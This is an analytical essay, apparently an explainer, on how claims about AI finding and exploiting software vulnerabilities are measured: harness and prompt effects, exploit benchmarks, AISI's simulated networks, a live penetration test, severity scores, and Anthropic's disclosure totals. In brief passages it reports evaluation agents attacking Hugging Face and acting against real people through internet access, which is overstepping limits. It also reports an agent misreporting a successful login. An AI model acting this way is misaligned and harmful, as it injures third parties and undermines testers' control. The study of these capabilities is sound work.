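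Galea Curmi and Wilde ran something close to this comparison on a real program whose vulnerabilities were not public at the time. They kept most of DeepSec fixed and changed the prompt. The minimal prompt only asked the model to look for vulnerabilities in a file. The engineered prompt added a security role, a table of vulnerability types and advice on avoiding false alarms. The figures are confirmed vulnerabilities per run, averaged over two runs.

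| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 6.5 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 21 | 8 |

The engineered prompt more than doubled what GLM-5.1 found but barely helped GPT-5.5. Going from GLM-5.1 with the minimal prompt to GPT-5.5 with the engineered one adds 56 vulnerabilities. The prompt accounts for 41 of these (73%) if we change it before the model, but only 6.5 (12%) if we change it after. The prompt helped the better model less, whereas the harness in the invented example helped the better model more. This is presumably because GPT-5.5 had already learned most of what the prompt explained. The prompt also changed how the models ranked, since GPT-5.5 found more vulnerabilities than Composer-2.5 with the minimal prompt but fewer with the engineered one.

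Two runs is a small sample, and Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that a model's total can shift by a third from one run to the next. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Composer-2.5 could easily be chance, but the gain for GLM-5.1 is too large to dismiss as chance. The rest of the harness stayed the same, so the experiment also provides little evidence about how a model would perform without one.

A more elaborate harness is not always better. When Galea Curmi and Wilde added a map of how the program's functions connect to the engineered prompt, GLM-5.1's total fell from 71.5 to 42, and only Gemma found more with the map. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using models to look for logic bugs, which are flaws where a program breaks its own rules without crashing, and the simplest worked best.

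Different models also find different vulnerabilities, which a count doesn't show. Echo gave its three models the same harness, code and checks, yet only one of the 121 issues appeared in all three models' results, and 100 appeared in only one model's. If the results depended almost entirely on the harness, changing the model should have made less difference. But some of the difference is chance, because the same model also gives different results when it runs twice. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, a single run found, on average, between 68% and 91% of the vulnerabilities that the model found across two runs.

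Another useful comparison is with automatic tools that use no language model. Google regularly runs both Big Sleep and a fuzzer called Fuzzilli on the part of Chrome that executes JavaScript. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, reports that over six months Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli 37. Comparing the specific bugs showed an overlap of a quarter, but this method tends to miss some overlap. Dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 put it at about 60%. On the higher estimate, finding most of these vulnerabilities required neither a language model nor the harness around it.

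### Spending and the Berkeley ranking

Improvements that come from a bigger budget can be mistaken for the effect of a better model or a better harness. When Galea Curmi and Wilde gave GLM-5.1 the engineered prompt, it found 2.3 times as many vulnerabilities, but the cost of a run rose more than fivefold, from about $13 to $71. Some of the prompt's apparent benefit may have come from making the model work longer, and running the minimal prompt five times might have done nearly as well.

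Epoch AI raises the same problem about the vulnerabilities found after Mythos Preview's release. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times the baseline, in May. The rise coincided with usage credits from Anthropic and additional investment from a similar OpenAI programme. If the organisations also spent 3.6 times as much on searching, they found as many vulnerabilities per dollar as before, and the figures would be consistent with no improvement in the tools.

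That reading would still be slightly pessimistic. The easiest flaws tend to be found first, so extra spending should normally turn up fewer flaws per dollar. If the number of flaws found kept pace with spending, the tools or the people using them had probably improved somewhat. To settle the question, someone would have to test an older model with the same harness, targets and budget, and publish the result.

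The same difficulty affects a ranking by the Vulnerability Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, which tracks public CVEs attributed to AI agents and ranks the systems in eight categories. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that AISLE came first in three of them: total confirmed vulnerabilities, range of types, and coverage of the most dangerous types. Anthropic and Google came first in one each. In a forum comment, Fort puts AISLE ahead of Anthropic in four of the eight. Fort takes this as evidence that a good system built on widely available models can match Mythos Preview at finding flaws, though not at exploiting them.

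The ranking is reasonable evidence that AISLE is good at finding vulnerabilities and getting them fixed. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model or the harness matters more, because it compares whole organisations, each with its own budget, staff and choice of targets. AISLE had been searching OpenSSL since 2025, for example, and Fort admits that nobody outside Anthropic knows how thoroughly Anthropic searched it. Fort also says that AISLE's models can be fine-tuned, meaning trained further for the task. If AISLE improved its models as well as its harness, its success isn't due to the harness alone.

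Public CVEs also leave out most of what Anthropic has reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* cites a count by the security company VulnCheck that more than 23,000 findings from Anthropic's programme had led to 126 published CVEs, or about one in 180. Many of the findings may be duplicates, unconfirmed or too minor for a CVE, but others are probably waiting for a fix. A company that sends a few well-prepared reports to responsive maintainers could therefore rank above one that has found far more vulnerabilities, if they are ranked by CVE count.

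### Is a harness stored human expertise?

A harness may contain years of its authors' experience. The engineered prompt in DeepSec explains what types of vulnerability to look for, nano-analyzer includes worked examples, and clearbluejar's extra stage makes the model ask a question that any experienced researcher would ask. Someone could conclude that the finds belong to the people who put this knowledge in:

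1. A harness tells the model where to look, what to look for and how to check it.
2. Security experts supplied that knowledge.
3. If a discovery depends on knowledge that experts supplied for it, the discovery is partly theirs.
4. So when a model finds a flaw in such a harness, the discovery is not wholly the AI's own.

The usual reply is that people build the harness once and then reuse it. Fort wrote nano-analyzer's prompts before anyone knew about the 26-year-old FreeBSD bug, and used the same ones for all 35,000 files. The prompts contained general advice, like a textbook, and textbook authors don't share the credit for each flaw a reader finds. But this reply applies only to general harnesses. An Album harness that tries long captions includes a guess about this particular flaw, however many times people run it. The rediscovery of the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found is also a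 less clear case than the new bugs, because Fort wrote the prompts after that flaw became public and could have unintentionally tuned them towards it.

The argument also rules out too much if it covers general knowledge. Models learn about buffer overflows from text that people wrote, so the knowledge inside the model is stored human expertise as well. If using that knowledge meant a discovery wasn't the AI's own, no language model could make a discovery of its own, whatever its harness, and neither could most human researchers, who also learned from other people.

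Galea Curmi and Wilde's results suggest that some of this knowledge is moving from the harness into the model. The engineered prompt raised GLM-5.1's total by 134% but GPT-5.5's by only 8%. The expertise in that prompt therefore explains little of what GPT-5.5 found, although the ranking, splitting and checking that DeepSec did in both conditions may explain more.

AI is also writing more of the harness. Swelljoe says Claude wrote most of the software for the test of Mythos Preview's nine flaws. In *Myths in R2Land*, the developer pancake (2026) describes submitting radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, to Anthropic's scanning service and using GPT-6.1 to build a prompt for the scan. Two weeks later, 372 reports arrived, and pancake spotted no false positives. Pancake thinks the prompt helped Mythos reach some obscure parts of the code, but also gives much of the credit to Anthropic's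 private harness, which built radare2 with a memory checker, ran it and verified the findings. Outsiders can't say how much of the result came from Mythos, the GPT-6.1 prompt or the harness.

A model that starts without a security harness is easier to judge. In *To the Frontier and Back Again*, McIntosh (2026) gave frontier models a goal and an empty directory, and they found a confirmed zero-day in Windows in 76 minutes, with some human help. Among the models that anyone can download, GLM succeeded without help, while most of the others needed human prompting. The models presumably had to write any notes, scripts and tests they used. When a model does that, the objection about stored expertise applies only to its training and to the human prompting. Pointing the model to the right component of Windows would matter much more than telling it to keep trying.

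## Planted bugs, test networks and real targets

A tester can help an AI by choosing an easier target, as well as through the prompt or the harness. Album has one missing length check somewhere in 2,000 files, and nobody knows it is there. If a tester instead wrote a ten-line program with the same mistake and the AI found it, "the AI found a buffer overflow" would be just as true as if it had found the one in Album.

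The table orders the usual targets by how much the tester has arranged, from most to least. Difficulty doesn't follow the same order, since a puzzle can be harder to break than a real server that nobody has updated for years.

| Target | What the tester arranges | What success shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle challenge | A small system with a weakness and a hidden flag | The AI has a particular skill | Searching a large system and combining skills |
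| Planted bugs in a real program | The flaws and their locations | The AI can search real code | Whether accidental flaws are as easy to spot |
| Known flaw to reproduce or exploit | The flaw, usually with a description | The AI can turn a flaw into a crash or an exploit | Finding the flaw in the first place |
| Simulated network | The machines and usually a route through them | The AI can carry out many steps in a row | Real users, and usually defenders |
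| Live software | Only the choice of program | The flaw exists in code that people use | How many flaws the AI missed |
| Live network with defenders | Permission and limits | The AI can get into a real organisation | How it would do against a different one |

Practitioners call the puzzles "capture the flag". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its own puzzles by difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level puzzle before April 2025, and that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

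### Planted bugs and the real ones beside them

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge held its final in August 2025. DARPA reports that the organisers inserted 70 bugs into real open-source programs totalling 54 million lines of code. The competing systems had to find and repair the bugs. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company whose system came second. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted bugs (77%) and patched 43.

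They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. This was possible because the competition used real software, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. The maintainers of one program independently found and fixed one of the 18, DARPA notes. In the semi-final a year earlier, the systems had found 22 planted bugs but only one real flaw, DARPA (2024) reported. That flaw, in SQLite, prompted Google's Big Sleep search. The final used 28 code repositories, compared with 5 in the semi-final, which probably explains part of the rise.

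The organisers knew there were 70 planted bugs, so they know that the systems missed 16. Nobody knows how many accidental flaws the 54 million lines of code contain, so the 18 that the systems found could be a large share of them or a tiny one. But people who plant bugs may unintentionally make them easy to spot, and the 18 accidental flaws show that the systems could find at least some bugs that nobody had planted.

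Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total cost of computing and language models at $359,000, or about $152 per successful task. The $152 average counts every team's proofs, patches and reports separately. Dividing the total by the 72 distinct flaws, planted and real, gives about $5,000 per flaw, including attempts to patch it.

Booz Allen, a consultancy, has an index for rating AI models. The easy test is to find planted vulnerabilities in a small section of code, and the difficult test is to find new ones in a large section. This is probably the right order, but the tests differ in both the amount of code and the type of flaw. If a model did well on one test and badly on the other, either difference might be the reason.

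### Old flaws as exam questions

CyberGym draws its historical vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. An agent gets the old, vulnerable code and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. In the original tests by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, the AI found about 2% of the flaws but discovered 17 new bugs, 15 of them zero-days, according to NYU Tandon's *AI agents are getting better at writing code*.

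The scoring helps explain how a test about old flaws can turn up new ones. An input that crashes both the original program and the repaired one earns no credit, but it may have triggered a flaw that nobody has reported.

Two newer tests require a working exploit, not just a crash. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview's results on both. One of them, ExploitBench, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. A program then checks for 16 separate achievements, from triggering the flaw to running the attacker's own commands. Mythos Preview reached the top level for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it for any flaw in the standard harness, though one reached it for two with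 a private harness.

ExploitGym is much larger, with 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many other programs. The models had two hours for each flaw, and the testers switched off some of the usual defences. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags, but only 157 counted as successes because in the other 69 cases it had used a different flaw from the one in the task. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, retrieved 36 flags, of which 15 counted as successes.

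A criminal wouldn't care which flaw worked. For measuring what damage a model could do, 226 is the better number. For measuring whether it can exploit a particular flaw that somebody hands it, 157 is better. (ExploitGym was also the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face.)

### From 32 prepared steps to no prepared route

AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" has a prepared attack path of 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the path, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

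A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries, which no model had done before, so it had probably improved.

AISI concluded from the April test only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

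AISI then built harder networks, including one called Zero Energy. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Nobody planted a way in. AISI published these results in December:

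| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five hours in Constantin's title come from a single run of GPT-6.2 Astra, which took about a third of the median time and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

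Zero Energy was still easier in some ways than a well-run company's network. Nobody was actively defending the test network, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the testers had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get the same results.

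### Ten professionals and a university network

Few organisations let an AI attack systems that people are using. AISI had models look for misconfigurations in its own cloud research platform (*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*). Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) went further and had agents and people attack the same live network (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*).

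The network belonged to a large research university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines. Ten security professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours to work. The agents got the same starting machine and student-level access. One agent, ARTEMIS, was a harness built by Lin and colleagues in which a supervising model assigns work to other agents and another component checks their reports.

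The better of two ARTEMIS configurations came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. But the scoring gave extra points for severe and technically complex flaws, and two people had more valid findings, with 13 each. Lin and colleagues also had an interest in ARTEMIS doing well, though they published its code so that others could try it.

ARTEMIS made mistakes that a person looking at the screen wouldn't have made. It reported that default passwords had worked when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also largely missed a serious weakness that 80% of the professionals found, because reaching it meant using a graphical interface. But ARTEMIS broke into an old server that all the people had given up on. Their browsers couldn't open it because its encryption was outdated, while ARTEMIS could reach it from the command line.

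The test ran on a real university network, but the IT staff knew about it and manually approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A researcher also watched every agent and could stop it. The study shows how well the agents could find weaknesses on a live network, but not whether they could have done so without getting caught. It also used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so it is a poor guide to what the Astra models could do there.

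In the same study, puzzle scores did not show how much the choice of harness would matter on a live network. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in a simpler harness called CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the live network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS and 19.4 in CyAgent, which came last.

### Do tests exaggerate what AI can do?

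People often argue that success on an artificial target overstates an AI's ability because the AI can count on there being a solution, nobody defends the target, and the answer may be in the training data. Each of these reasons applies to different targets.

An agent that knows a solution exists has a reason to keep looking. If it knows that Album contains a planted bug and has read 99% of Album without finding it, the bug must be in the last 1%. Without that guarantee, stopping might be sensible. On the university network, OpenAI's Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes.

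Lin and colleagues also tested how much hints would help ARTEMIS find four vulnerabilities that people had found and it had missed. The hints ranged from a detailed description to just the name of the machine. With hints, ARTEMIS found each vulnerability at least once. When it had only the machine's name or a little general information, it rarely found the right one and usually reported something minor instead. Knowing what kind of weakness a machine has therefore seems to help much more than knowing only that it has one. That makes the objection stronger against ExploitBench, where the model receives the patch, than against the AI Cyber Challenge, where the systems had millions of lines of code to search.

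The lack of defenders is a more serious problem for simulated networks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored 52% on evasion, against the older model's 51%, so it was apparently no better at avoiding notice. Irregular also found that the model couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's results, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning, and Zero Energy followed many but perhaps not all of the usual recommendations.

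Still, plenty of real networks have defenders who notice nothing. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had its own experts attack two critical infrastructure organisations. They gained extensive control of both networks, but only one organisation detected and contained the initial break-in, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two organisations are too few to estimate how common this is. The attackers were also human professionals, who may be harder to detect than an agent that has learned on networks without alarms.

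As for training data, the flaws in CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym are all public, and so are exploits for some of them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, it scored only 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That looks like memorisation, but the new flaws may simply be harder, especially as OpenAI wanted a test that the model wouldn't ace. A fairer check would be to give both sets to an older model whose training ended before any of the flaws became public. If it also did much worse on the newer set, difficulty would be the likelier explanation. (OpenAI's 100% may not be comparable with Mythos Preview's 21 out of 41 either, because MindFort, a security company, describes OpenAI's set as having 20 flaws.)

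There is also evidence that models can do this work without having seen the answer. Cheng and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. All the flaws were reported after the training data of every model compared ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12, with up to eight tries at each. On ExploitBench, it carried out a plan that Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's creators, had privately discussed with another expert and dismissed as too complicated. Lee says nothing about the technique was public.

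Memorisation is therefore a good reason to doubt a high score on old flaws, but not a score on newly planted bugs or a private network. The lack of defenders affects almost every test here.

### Do tests hide what AI can do?

The opposite argument is that tests understate ability, because they limit time and money and because one missed step can fail a whole run. AISI stopped each attempt at The Last Ones after 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. GPT-6 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, so with a one-day limit it would have solved at most 5 of the 11.

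Small changes in a model's reliability at each step can greatly change how often it completes an attack. Suppose the 32 steps of The Last Ones must happen in order and the model has the same chance of completing each one. To finish 30% of its runs, it needs a 96.3% chance at each step, since 0.963^32 is about 0.3. To finish 60%, it needs 98.4%, so an improvement of about two percentage points at each step would double the number of completed attacks. A model with a 90% chance at each step could look almost useless, because it would finish only about 3% of its runs.

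Real attacks don't quite fit these assumptions. Under them, Mythos Preview should have completed about 18 steps on average, but it completed 22, so the steps evidently weren't equally hard. An intruder who gets stuck on a real network can also look for another route, while a prepared path may not offer one. AISI partly addresses this by reporting the average number of steps completed as well as the number of complete attacks.

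If an attacker has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, five independent attempts give it an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts on a test network can be independent because each one starts afresh. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can change the passwords and block the way in, so later attempts would be less likely to succeed.

Testers may also take away tools that an attacker would have. AISI used to give agents internet access in some cyber evaluations because an attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that in a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk evaluations, and by October it had tightened its controls on internet access and begun monitoring runs as they happened. These precautions are sensible,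 but an agent that can't look up documentation or download a tool during a test may do worse than it would in a criminal's hands.

The two arguments are compatible. A score under a tight budget is a minimum for what the model could do on the same test with more time, but not for what it could do to a company. If an attack needs ten hours to work on the test network, a company's defenders might stop it in the first hour.

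### What is still synthetic without a planted way in?

Zero Energy doesn't fit neatly into the order at the start of this section. AISI arranged the whole network but not the solution. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether models could discover an attack path as well as exploit it. People use "synthetic" for several properties that usually occur together, but Zero Energy has only some of them.

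| Test | Did someone plant the weakness? | Did the testers know of a weakness? | Were people relying on the systems? | Did anyone fight back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge, planted bugs | Yes | Yes | No, these were copies | No |
| AI Cyber Challenge, 18 real flaws | No | No | No, these were copies | No |
| ExploitGym | No | Yes, but not always a usable one | No, these were copies | No |
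| The Last Ones | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Zero Energy | No | No | No | No |
| University network | No | Not beforehand | Yes | No, by agreement |

The first two columns matter most for judging discovery, and in them Zero Energy is more like the university network than like The Last Ones. When GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, AISI couldn't have been sure that a way in existed. The Astra models may still have guessed that there was one, since an agent that suspects it is being tested has some reason to expect a solution. But they had no hint about where to look, and the testers couldn't have leaked a solution because they didn't know one.

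When judging discovery, it also matters whether the software is real, even if the network isn't. If somebody sets up a pretend company, installs the actual version of Album on its server, and an agent finds the caption flaw, the flaw is real because every website running Album has it. The three zero-days that turned up in Irregular's test suite were real for the same reason. If the agent instead gets in because the tester gave an imaginary employee too many permissions, it has shown that it can recognise that kind of mistake, but nobody outside the test needs to fix anything.

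The last two columns matter more for judging the danger to real companies, and in those columns Zero Energy is just as artificial as the easier network. The pretend company had no staff to notice odd behaviour or phone the IT department. Yet a real network can be easier to attack than an artificial one. Zero Energy was new and had been through a government design review. The university's network had monthly scans and strict patching rules, but it still contained a server so old that modern browsers wouldn't open it.

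The set-up error is harder to weigh. It gave the models initial access that they weren't meant to have, so their perfect success rate doesn't show how often they would have succeeded without it. Real companies misconfigure their networks too, though, so an accidental opening is in one sense more realistic than anything AISI could have planted. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the access wasn't enough by itself to solve the range, and the Astra models must have done something that the older model couldn't.

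## Novelty, severity and exploitability

An AI can find a new flaw in real software, with nobody steering it, and the flaw may still be one that no attacker could use. How dangerous a flaw is depends on how far somebody has taken it up a ladder that starts with a crash and ends with an attack:

| Rung | What it takes | Album's caption flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Some input makes the program fail | A very long caption stops a test copy |
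| Security flaw | The failure lets someone do what the owner doesn't allow | The caption overwrites memory it shouldn't touch |
| Reachable flaw | An attacker can supply the input on systems as people actually run them | Any visitor, not just the site's owner, can add captions |
| Working exploit | Somebody has code or input that gives an attacker data or control | A caption runs the attacker's commands on a test server with its defences off |
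| Exploit against a hardened system | The exploit still works with the usual protections on | The caption does the same on a fully protected server |
| Use in the wild | Attackers use it on systems they don't own | A criminal takes over somebody's photograph site |

Some flaws skip the first rung. For example, a login page can let in the wrong people without crashing. It can also be hard to tell how high a flaw will get until somebody tries to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues write that, from reading the code, they might have expected a standard defence to make the FreeBSD flaw unexploitable. When Mythos Preview tried to exploit it, the defence turned out not to cover that part of the code. In the Linux kernel, by contrast, the model found many flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it couldn't exploit any of them, because the kernel has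 several layers of defence.

### What "zero-day" leaves out

"Zero-day" describes who knows about a flaw, regardless of what anyone can do with it. The Linux flaws were zero-days, but they had no exploit. The attack system exploit_agent apparently broke into real websites through flaws that already had patches, so it reached the top of the ladder without a zero-day.

Even as a measure of novelty, the word has more than one meaning. Carlini and colleagues take it to mean "undiscovered", while Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, use it for flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. Suppose a spy agency found the caption flaw in 2023 and told nobody. An AI that found it in 2026 would have found a flaw that was unknown to the maintainers but already discovered. Nobody outside the agency could tell that it had been found before,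 so whether the maintainers knew about the flaw is the more practical test.

Other people reserve "zero-day" for flaws that attackers are already using. Fortune (2026) comes close to this definition by describing a zero-day exploit as "a cyberattack that takes advantage of a previously unknown security vulnerability". By that standard, a flaw exploited only on a researcher's computer wouldn't count, and neither would most of the zero-days that AI companies have announced.

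A flaw can also stop being new before its finder reports it. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public record of its findings. Maintainers had fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Any of these that Claude found before the fix were zero-days at the time but known vulnerabilities by the time Anthropic reported them.

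### Curl's two batches of reports

Mythos Preview's May 2026 report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, though Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, notes that only the AI had confirmed them. After some hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three others described shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the team called the remaining one "just a bug". Epoch AI counted all four that the team didn't accept as false positives, although the bug was real. The report also listed about twenty bugs that the model hadn't called vulnerabilities, and barely any of those were false positives.

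Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was primarily marketing. Curl was an unusually hard place to find bugs, though, because other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 fixes there in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg acknowledges that those tools had easier bugs to find. In October, his *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* announced a high-severity flaw, only the third since 2021, along with 21 lesser ones. The May scan had missed the high-severity flaw, unless it was in newer code. Stenberg didn't say who or what had found it, but AI probably played some part, since he wrote soon afterwards that every report curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent.

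In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl an email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. Anthropic rated one as medium severity and the other 44 as low. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five, all as low. They judged another 36 to be bugs but not vulnerabilities, and three not to be bugs at all. The last report was completely wrong, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described.

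Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, but only 5 (11%) to a vulnerability. Stenberg thinks the reports were of high quality but used the word "vulnerability" much too readily. The maintainers had also recently raised their requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so the same reports would probably have produced more than five a year earlier. Other projects use different thresholds. Mozilla's lowest security rating covers bugs that are annoying but far from harmful, such as a safe crash, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Curl's maintainers might well classify those as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

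### One hundred reports, four headlines

Suppose an AI sends Album's maintainers 100 reports and calls every one a vulnerability. Twelve are wrong. Of the 88 that describe real bugs, 30 are security flaws. Other people had already reported six of those, which leaves 24 zero-days. The AI manages to write working exploits for three of the 24.

| Headline | What it counts |
|---|---|
| AI reports 100 vulnerabilities in Album | Everything the AI called a vulnerability |
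| AI finds 88 real bugs in Album | Reports that point to a mistake in the code |
| AI finds 24 zero-days in Album | Security flaws the maintainers didn't know about |
| AI exploits three new flaws in Album | Zero-days with a working exploit |

All four headlines are true, but choosing a different one can also change which AI looks better. If another AI sent only ten reports, all of zero-days, and wrote exploits for five, it would score lower on the first three counts and higher on the last.

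### What the Glasswing totals count

Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for using Mythos Preview to secure important software. Alongside it, Anthropic searches open-source projects with Mythos Preview and other Claude models, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the results. These are the totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
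| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

These results could be described as nearly 38,000 vulnerabilities or as 629. The stages also don't form a simple funnel, because many of the reported findings had skipped the outside review.

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. That rate shouldn't be applied to all 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to those that look most severe. "Valid" also covers duplicates of earlier reports and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. A similarly generous standard would count a high share of curl's November batch as valid, while curl's own standard would count a low share. Curl is probably an extreme case, since nearly all of its 45 reports were low-severity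 to begin with.

No row shows how many findings the maintainers confirmed. "Acknowledged" means only that they replied, and a reply can be a rejection. A patch is better evidence, but it doesn't prove there was a vulnerability, because maintainers also fix ordinary bugs.

The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in June that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was withholding the details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). As of May, the latest count before then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high-severity and critical flaws reported to them. The shortage of patches is weak evidence that the flaws weren't real. Anthropic says some maintainers asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up, and curl's maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for July. Schneier's objection to the secrecy is stronger. Anthropic publishes a digital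 fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, which will let outsiders check later that it hasn't changed the details, but not whether the flaw is real.

In September, Garrity also found that the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, while the detailed ledger behind it listed only 202 as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicates. Some of the gap may be due to delay, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and benefits if people think it counts more carefully, but anyone can check these figures against Anthropic's own pages.

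People often confuse these figures with a separate total that Anthropic reported in May. It said its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high-severity or critical flaws in their own software. One partner, Cloudflare, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high-severity or critical.

### Where severity scores come from

To get a CVSS score, somebody answers a short list of questions in an online calculator, and a formula turns the answers into the score. The questions cover whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account, whether the victim has to do anything, and how much the attacker could read, change or disable.

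Version 3.1 of the calculator gives Album's caption flaw four different scores, depending on who can add captions and what a long one can do:

| | The caption only crashes the site | The caption gives full control |
|---|---|---|
| Any visitor can add captions | 7.5 | 9.8 |
| Only an administrator can | 4.9 | 7.2 |

The person scoring a flaw has to know how much an attacker could do with it, but often nobody has tried to write an exploit. Scorers who assume the worst will give the flaw a higher severity score, even if a modern server's defences would limit the damage to a crash.

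The basic score also ignores how many people use the affected feature. Stenberg (2025), in *CVSS is dead to us*, argues that this makes it a poor fit for curl, which runs in billions of installations with very different settings. Curl's team rates flaws on four levels, from low to critical, and publishes no number. When a CVE entry lacks a score, CISA adds one. In late 2024 it gave a critical score of 9.1 to a curl flaw that the maintainers had rated low because it needed special circumstances. Stenberg complained and proposed 5.3, and within ninety minutes CISA had cut the score to 3.4.

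AI models also tend to give flaws high severity ratings. Garrity reports that, among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called 51.3% high or critical. Even the maintainers, who know the software best, considered about half of these flaws serious, which is still a lot.

A severity rating can reasonably be higher than the practical danger. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out whether an attacker could use a bug. It rates certain kinds of memory error "high" because it assumes that somebody could exploit any of them with enough effort. This makes sense for deciding what to fix, because wrongly dismissing one dangerous bug could do more harm than fixing several harmless ones, but it makes the ratings less useful for judging what an AI could do as an attacker. Mozilla's "critical" rating doesn't help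 with that either, because it covers the same kinds of flaw as "high" and the only difference is that the flaw is public or attackers are known to be using it.

### Finding and exploiting flaws in Firefox

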